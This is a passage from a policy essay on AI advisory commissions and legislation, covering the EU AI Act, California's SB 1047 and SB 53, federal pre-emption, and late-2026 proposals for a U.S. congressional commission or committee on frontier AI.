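The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt and Bajraktari founded the Special Competitive Studies Project the same year. Winters calls it a privatised version of the commission, with money from one of Schmidt's philanthropic funds. Bajraktari told the Senate that the project was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the commission, and that Henry Kissinger had urged its founders to model it on a study project he ran for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s.

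The project mostly produces new advice, unlike CSC 2.0, which scored the Solarium's recommendations every year. Its 2023 proposals included a national commission on automation and the future of work, nearly sixty years after President Johnson's. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Who is SCSP?* gives its mission as helping America win a technological and economic competition between now and 2030. The project also runs a large annual exhibition in Washington. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes drones flying over a crowd of technology executives and army officers at the June 2025 event.

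A successor body can keep good proposals alive, and the Solarium's experience suggests that one is worth funding. But Congress chose most members of the AI commission, a court made it open its meetings, and it had to report to the public. None of this applies to a private organisation, even one that presents itself as a continuation of the commission. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* argues that Schmidt and people close to him helped shape the 2022 chip subsidies and that companies he had invested in could benefit from them. The Project is a watchdog that campaigns against the influence of technology companies, and "could benefit" is a weak claim. Still, the conflict of interest is real, and after 2021 no disclosure or recusal rule for federal commissioners applied to it.

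### The European expert group

The European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group, whose 52 members included employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, as well as academics, trade unionists, and campaigners for consumers and digital rights. Unlike the American commissioners, many members openly represented particular interests, which made their conflicts of interest easier to see but did not remove them.

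The group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on April 8, 2019. That day one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, criticized them in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He and a machine-learning researcher from the retailer Zalando had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. Metzinger wrote that members from industry insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and that the chairman wanted "non-negotiable" taken out. The published text instead described some of these uses as "critical concerns". By Metzinger's count, only four of the 52 members were ethicists.

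Metzinger had lost the argument, so his account is not impartial, but he had taken part in the discussions, and readers could check that the final text contained no red lines. He also thought the guidelines were the best anyone had produced. His larger fear was "ethics washing", in which companies encourage long discussions of ethics to delay binding law. This is a version of Weldon Johnson's theory of commissions in which industry, rather than government, gains time.

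That fear has largely not come true. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that did call for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The European Commission used the seven requirements from the guidelines in a policy paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act became law in 2024. Its preamble, which is not itself binding, names the expert group and lists all seven requirements. Most of the requirements also have a counterpart in the binding rules, which apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit.

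| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to supervise a high-risk system and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, and standards of accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training data, with privacy left mostly to existing law |
| Transparency | Instructions for users of high-risk systems, and labels on chatbots and synthetic media |
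| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in training data, but no general duty of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Record-keeping, checks before sale, and fines |

The EU's AI Act is better evidence of influence than most commissions can offer, because the officials who drafted it said they were building on the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. Europe might still have adopted such rules without the group. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019 while seeking the presidency of the European Commission, and several of the act's requirements resemble principles in EU data protection law. The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, owe little to the group, because legislators added them during negotiations, after its work had ended.

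More of the red lines became law than Metzinger could have expected. The act prohibits social scoring and several other practices, such as indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. It does not apply to military systems, so it leaves his objection to autonomous weapons unaddressed. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025, before any of the duties for high-risk systems.

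Those duties, which follow the seven requirements most closely, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This is a fair reason, since a company cannot easily comply with a rule about "accuracy" if nobody has said how to measure it. But the requirements were by then more than six years old. The part of the group's work that its members had softened took effect first, probably because a ban on a named practice needs much less supporting detail than a duty to make a system robust.

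### California's veto and its working group

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it applied only to the largest and costliest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

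The same day, Newsom announced that he had asked three experts to help him develop a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a Berkeley dean who had previously worked at Microsoft. Li had published an article against SB 1047 the month before the veto, and she had founded an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. A sceptic could reasonably have expected the working group to bury the subject, or at least to endorse the veto.

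The group's final report of June 17, 2025 took no position on any bill, but argued for requiring developers to disclose more and for letting outsiders check what they disclosed. As part of its case, the report cited tobacco companies, which had known about the dangers of smoking long before the public did, to argue that a government should not depend on an industry's own account of its risks. It accepted that the evidence for the most extreme dangers of AI was uncertain, but did not treat that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

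Wiener had introduced a modest new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. After the report came out, he added public disclosure requirements that drew on it. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | The working group's report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose safety, security and testing practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
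| Training data and later effects | Developers should disclose these too | No equivalent requirement |
| Outside evaluation | Encourage it, and protect independent researchers from legal threats | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any, and researchers get no protection |
| Whistleblowers | Consider broad protection, possibly including contractors | Protects employees whose jobs involve managing the most serious risks |
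| Incidents | Developers must report them, and users may | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public may also report |
| Which developers to cover | Avoid relying on computing power alone, and update the criteria | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties for companies earning over $500 million a year, and annual advice on updates |

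Legislators followed the report most closely on disclosure and incident reporting, where a developer mainly has to tell people what it already knows. They followed it least on outside evaluation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the stricter duties. That is unlikely to deter such a company, so the law depends on publicity and on the company's wish not to be caught lying.

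SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047. This is awkward for Newsom, who gave SB 1047's focus on the largest models as his main reason for vetoing it. His real objection may have been to the bill's duty of care and the liability that came with it, which are absent from SB 53.

In one sense, the veto and the report clearly delayed regulation, because most of SB 1047 would have taken effect at the start of 2025, and SB 53 took effect a year later with weaker duties. But they may also have made regulation possible. The legislature had already passed the stronger bill, so the person who needed persuading was the governor, who also appointed the experts. Their report let him sign a law on frontier AI without admitting that he had been wrong to reject the previous one.

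But the comparison with SB 1047 assumes that Newsom might have signed it. If he would have vetoed any bill with such strong liability, the realistic alternative to SB 53 was no law, and the working group probably helped. It finished in under nine months and gave Wiener a list of measures that the governor's advisers had supported. Some companies also changed their position. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had offered only guarded support for SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. The working group most likely made a weaker law easier to pass, and Newsom's earlier veto had done more than the report to rule out a stronger one.

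### Can SB 53 survive federal pre-emption?

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. The main threat to both is pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On November 20, congressional Republicans tried to put a pre-emption clause into the annual defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025). They failed, but a must-pass bill can carry a measure against regulation as easily as it can carry a commission's proposals.

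President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and as of early December 2026 Congress has not passed a statute that overrides SB 53. Drafts of pre-emption bills often exempt "generally applicable" laws, roughly those that do not single out AI. LawAI found no court decisions settling what the phrase means for AI. SB 53 would have trouble qualifying on almost any reading, because it applies only to companies that train frontier models.

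Two international bodies have a narrower task than any of these commissions, because they assess evidence and leave legislation to governments. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, involves about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, and it recommends no particular policy. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and must report every year without telling governments what to do. Scientists at the Surgeon General's workshop on pornography accepted a similar limit in 1986. This limit makes it easier for people from rival countries to agree, and a yearly report can keep up with the technology better than one written at the end of a two-year study.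 But neither body drafts laws for legislators to enact or can require companies to share information.

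## Proposals for a commission on frontier AI

Panels that only assess evidence leave legislators to decide how to act on it, and at the end of 2026 the U.S. Congress had not decided. In September a researcher who had just left Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for action. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Some people want it to appoint a commission, others want a special committee of legislators, and others want it to pass one of the existing bills.

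### Baird's commission

Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, set out a plan for a commission on October 23. Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and previously advised the secretary of commerce. She wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission and give it six months to make an initial report. The members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. They would answer four questions:

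- What is the federal government's role, what abilities does it need to build, and what could it do in an emergency in the meantime?
- What are the responsibilities of the companies that develop and use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- What information should developers, government agencies and allied countries share, so that regulators can see risks early?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including agreements with China?

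Baird thinks the government should require independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews right away, without waiting for the commission's report. As of early December 2026, Congress had not created the commission.

Each of the four questions could occupy a commission by itself, and Tama found that narrow mandates work better. The fourth also depends mostly on the president, who conducts foreign policy. Dropping it would probably improve the commission's chances of success.

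Baird's precedents are less encouraging than she suggests. The first is the congressional commission that reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War. It reported in March 1996, more than six years after the Berlin Wall fell, and the people Tama interviewed rated its impact slightly below the median. The 9/11 Commission, her second precedent, had far more influence but took about 20 months to report. As an example of speed, she cites a task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002. Within six months, it produced a plan for sharing intelligence. But Baird used to run the foundation, so she is not an impartial judge of its work. A private foundation can also choose a task force's members without waiting for a statute or for party leaders.

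### A committee of legislators

Baird's think tank has also published a different plan, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It argues for a committee drawn from both chambers to address the danger that automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI, could make progress too fast for people to supervise. The committee's members would all be legislators, so it would not be an expert commission.

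Several senators want something similar. On December 7 Elissa Slotkin (2026) of Michigan called for a joint committee with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress formed in 1946. No committee can pass a law alone, but the atomic energy committee could send bills to both chambers, which most joint committees cannot do. The committee is a mixed precedent, because critics came to think it was too close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

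Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, proposed a joint committee in November but wants to move bipartisan bills at the same time (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). John Hickenlooper (2026) of Colorado asked both candidates to consider a Senate-only select committee, as Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had in September. Representative Ted Lieu has privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. All of these were still proposals in early December.

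A select committee could start sooner than a commission, because either chamber can create it by its own vote, without the president's signature, and the members already have offices and some staff. But its members would be politicians with little technical knowledge, and they might divide by party, as the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks did. Other committees also protect their jurisdiction, and Solender reports that some House members privately "bristled" at the idea for that reason, though most of his sources thought it had wide support.

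Van Hollen would also bring back Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which Republicans closed in 1995. Moran (2026) makes the same case in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. A permanent office would already have a staff whenever a new technology caused alarm, but Congress would first have to rebuild it.

### The bills and the White House accord

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out three on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

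| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Safety standards set by the government |
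| Status on December 4, 2026 | Revised version, not law | Introduced, not law | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though she says they are still talking.

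The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments when they published an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

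The White House has taken a separate route, a voluntary accord that several companies signed with President Trump on September 29. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before they have standards to check against. The accord is still the only one of these routes that could produce outside inspection within weeks, but each company hires its own auditor, and no statute punishes a company for leaving.

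### A calendar for a commission

Six months is a short time for a commission to study AI, and it may take much longer than that just to get started. Mark Montgomery, who directed the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, told FDD that "a shocking number of commissions spend 12-18 months" on work that should take the first two months.

Suppose Congress passes a law creating Baird's commission in March 2027, which would be quick for a Congress that first meets in January. The six months begin once the members and staff are in place, and the proposals then go into the next annual defence bill. The table shows how the result depends on how long it takes to set up the commission.

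| | Two months to set up | 12 months to set up | 18 months to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress creates the commission | March 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Members and staff ready | May 2027 | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| Initial report | November 2027 | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| Next defence bill | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| Time from creation to law | 9 months | 21 months | 33 months |

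Even the first column is optimistic. It leaves one month between the report and the defence bill becoming law, but congressional committees write most of that bill by the summer, and the Solarium Commission published its report nine months before its proposals became law. In the last column, the report arrives after the next president has taken office. Baird hoped that Congress would be ready to regulate by the spring of 2027, but that would have required it to create the commission almost as soon as she proposed it.

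Congress could save some of this time by giving party leaders 15 days to appoint members, the shortest period Straus found in his study of congressional commissions. Montgomery recommends hiring a chief of staff from inside the government, who already knows how to arrange offices, hiring and a computer network.

Scores on a test called ARC-AGI-3 show how much AI can change while a commission works. The test places an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A commission that Congress had created in March 2026, and that kept to Baird's timetable of two months of preparation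 and six of study, would have reported in November, after this rise had taken place.

A commission on AI should concentrate on powers and procedures, such as who may inspect a model and who may order a company to stop using it, and leave technical thresholds to an agency that can revise them. One test cannot measure how dangerous a model is, and scores can jump when developers work on a particular kind of problem. Advice about powers and procedures goes out of date slowly because it depends little on current scores.

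Passing a bill would not necessarily bring rules into force quickly either. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the main rules would begin in September 2028, the same month that a commission that took a year to set up would issue its initial report. But the commission's proposals would still have to become law, and companies would then need time to prepare for them too.

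### What a commission would need to see

The companies that develop frontier AI hold most of the evidence about it. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do", referring in particular to unreleased models. Companies publish some of their own test results, but outsiders cannot easily tell what they have left out.

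To produce its own findings, a commission would need at least four things:

- **The models**, including unreleased ones, with enough computing power to test them. Testers would also need versions without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.
- **Company records** of internal tests, accidents, security failures and the share of research that AI now does.
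- **Employees** who can speak without their employer's permission and without losing their jobs.
- **Subpoena power**, which few congressional commissions have had, in case a company refuses.

Access to records alone would not be enough for the commission to check a company's claims. Suppose a company reports that its best unreleased model can complete 20 percent of its researchers' tasks. That figure depends on which tasks the company chose, how much computing power it let the model use and who judged the results. It might be 50 percent with easier tasks and 5 percent with harder ones. To check it, the commission would have to draw its own sample of tasks, run the model on them and have independent engineers judge the work.

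A new commission could not build a laboratory for its own experiments in six months. Even the 1970 pornography commission needed two years and a large budget for its own research. A new commission would do better to choose the questions and have CAISI or an independent testing organisation run the experiments. In her third question, Baird asks the commission to work out what developers should share with the government, but she does not ask for the commission to have subpoena power. Without it, members might have to recommend rules on access to evidence they had never been able to see.

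Some of this evidence would have to stay secret, because a full account of how to misuse a model would help people misuse it. But secrecy can easily go too far. In 2023 Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in closed meetings. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls this a consequential mistake. A commission could hear about security flaws in private and discuss policy in public. A government official, not the company concerned, should decide what to remove from the published report.

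### Using company experts without giving them control

Baird wants AI developers among the commissioners because they know how the models work and can say early whether a rule is practical. But executives also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and abstaining from votes on two chapters did too little to address their conflicts of interest. Outgoing Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns. In a poll that Newsweek cites, 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

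The commission could get most of the benefit of including company engineers by calling them as witnesses and technical advisers, without giving them a vote. The commission on software copyright managed without computer scientists as members, but its subject was simpler than frontier AI. A panel with no technical members might not notice if a witness misled it.

Another possibility is to limit the companies to a minority of the seats, as Congress did with researchers on the 1974 commission on human subjects. An AI commission could also publish its members' financial disclosures and exclude anyone with shares in a frontier developer. Excluding shareholders would disqualify many of the best-informed people, but not all of them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose warning alarmed Congress in September, gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. But people without a financial interest can still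 have very firm opinions, as Coxon does, and one senior House Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong."

California's working group showed that conflicts of interest do not always decide the result. But Congress cannot count on this, and the commission would lose little by limiting company votes if the companies had to provide evidence anyway.

### From a report to a law

Earlier commissions offer some guidance on how to get recommendations enacted, though for several design choices there is only one comparable case.

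| Design choice | Past evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Draft bills with the report | Worked for software copyright and the Solarium Commission | Fairly good, if legislators already want to act |
| Sitting legislators as members | Helped the Solarium Commission, but party pressures hampered Obama's debt commission | Mixed |
| Narrow mandate | Tama's statistics favour it, although the 9/11 Commission succeeded without one | Fairly good |
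| Duty to respond | Produced rules on research with prisoners and children, but not on people in mental institutions | Some, mainly from one commission |
| Temporary restriction until the report | The 1974 halt on fetal research, which ended on time | One case, covering only federally funded work |
| Initial report in six months | California's three experts took under nine months | A guess for a large commission that Congress creates |
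| Tests of unreleased models | None | A guess |

The three bills would make drafting much easier, because commissioners could compare them and recommend which parts to combine. They might, for example, choose between the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators and the independent organisations in the other two. A duty to respond would also be fairly simple, because all three bills give the Commerce Department the main role, so most recommendations would go to one secretary. The 1974 law allowed about eight months for an answer, which is too long for AI. Sixty days might be better, but no past commission shows whether a department could give a serious answer that quickly.

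Congress is harder to bind than a department. It could promise to vote on the commission's draft bill by a fixed date, a weaker version of the procedure for closing military bases. But for base closures Congress only had to accept or reject a list, while legislators would want to amend a long AI bill. Either chamber can also change its own rules to escape the promise.

A strict interim rule would make companies want the commission to report quickly, as the 1974 halt on fetal research did with scientists. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest version in September. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had issued safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Creating the department and writing the rules could take years, whereas Congress tied the end of the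 fetal research halt to a commission's deadline. A milder interim rule, such as mandatory incident reports and outside inspection of the most capable models, would be easier to pass but would give companies less reason to want a quick report.

### Should Congress appoint one?

The best argument against a commission is that Congress already has detailed bills, and a study would give members an excuse not to vote on them. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that learning about AI would waste staff time when a select committee could "do that work for me". If many members think this way, a new panel of either kind would leave fewer people working on legislation. California's experience is also a warning, because the law that followed its working group's report was weaker than the vetoed bill.

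But Congress can delay without a commission. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill not enacted by the time the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That should take little time because they can reuse the text, but they will need new hearings and votes.

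The argument for a commission is that legislators still disagree about what the government should do. The three frontier bills differ on who should test models and whether a company needs permission to release one. The bills would not override state laws, but a draft by Senate negotiators in September would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to restrain AI companies and slow development, while more moderate members of both parties want to speed up adoption.

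The new majority will also need Republican help. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override his veto. A bipartisan report could make it somewhat safer politically for Republican senators to support a law, especially if public alarm lasts until the report comes out. It would help less with disagreements about values, such as how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of China, because experts have no special authority on those.

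Congress can both pass a law and appoint a commission. The law, passed early in 2027, could cover emergency powers, incident reporting and access to unreleased models, while a small commission took on the harder questions of licensing, liability and limits on automated research. The law would give the commission evidence to work with and the public some protection if the commission reported late. The main risk is that legislators would feel less pressure to finish the rest after passing the easier measures.
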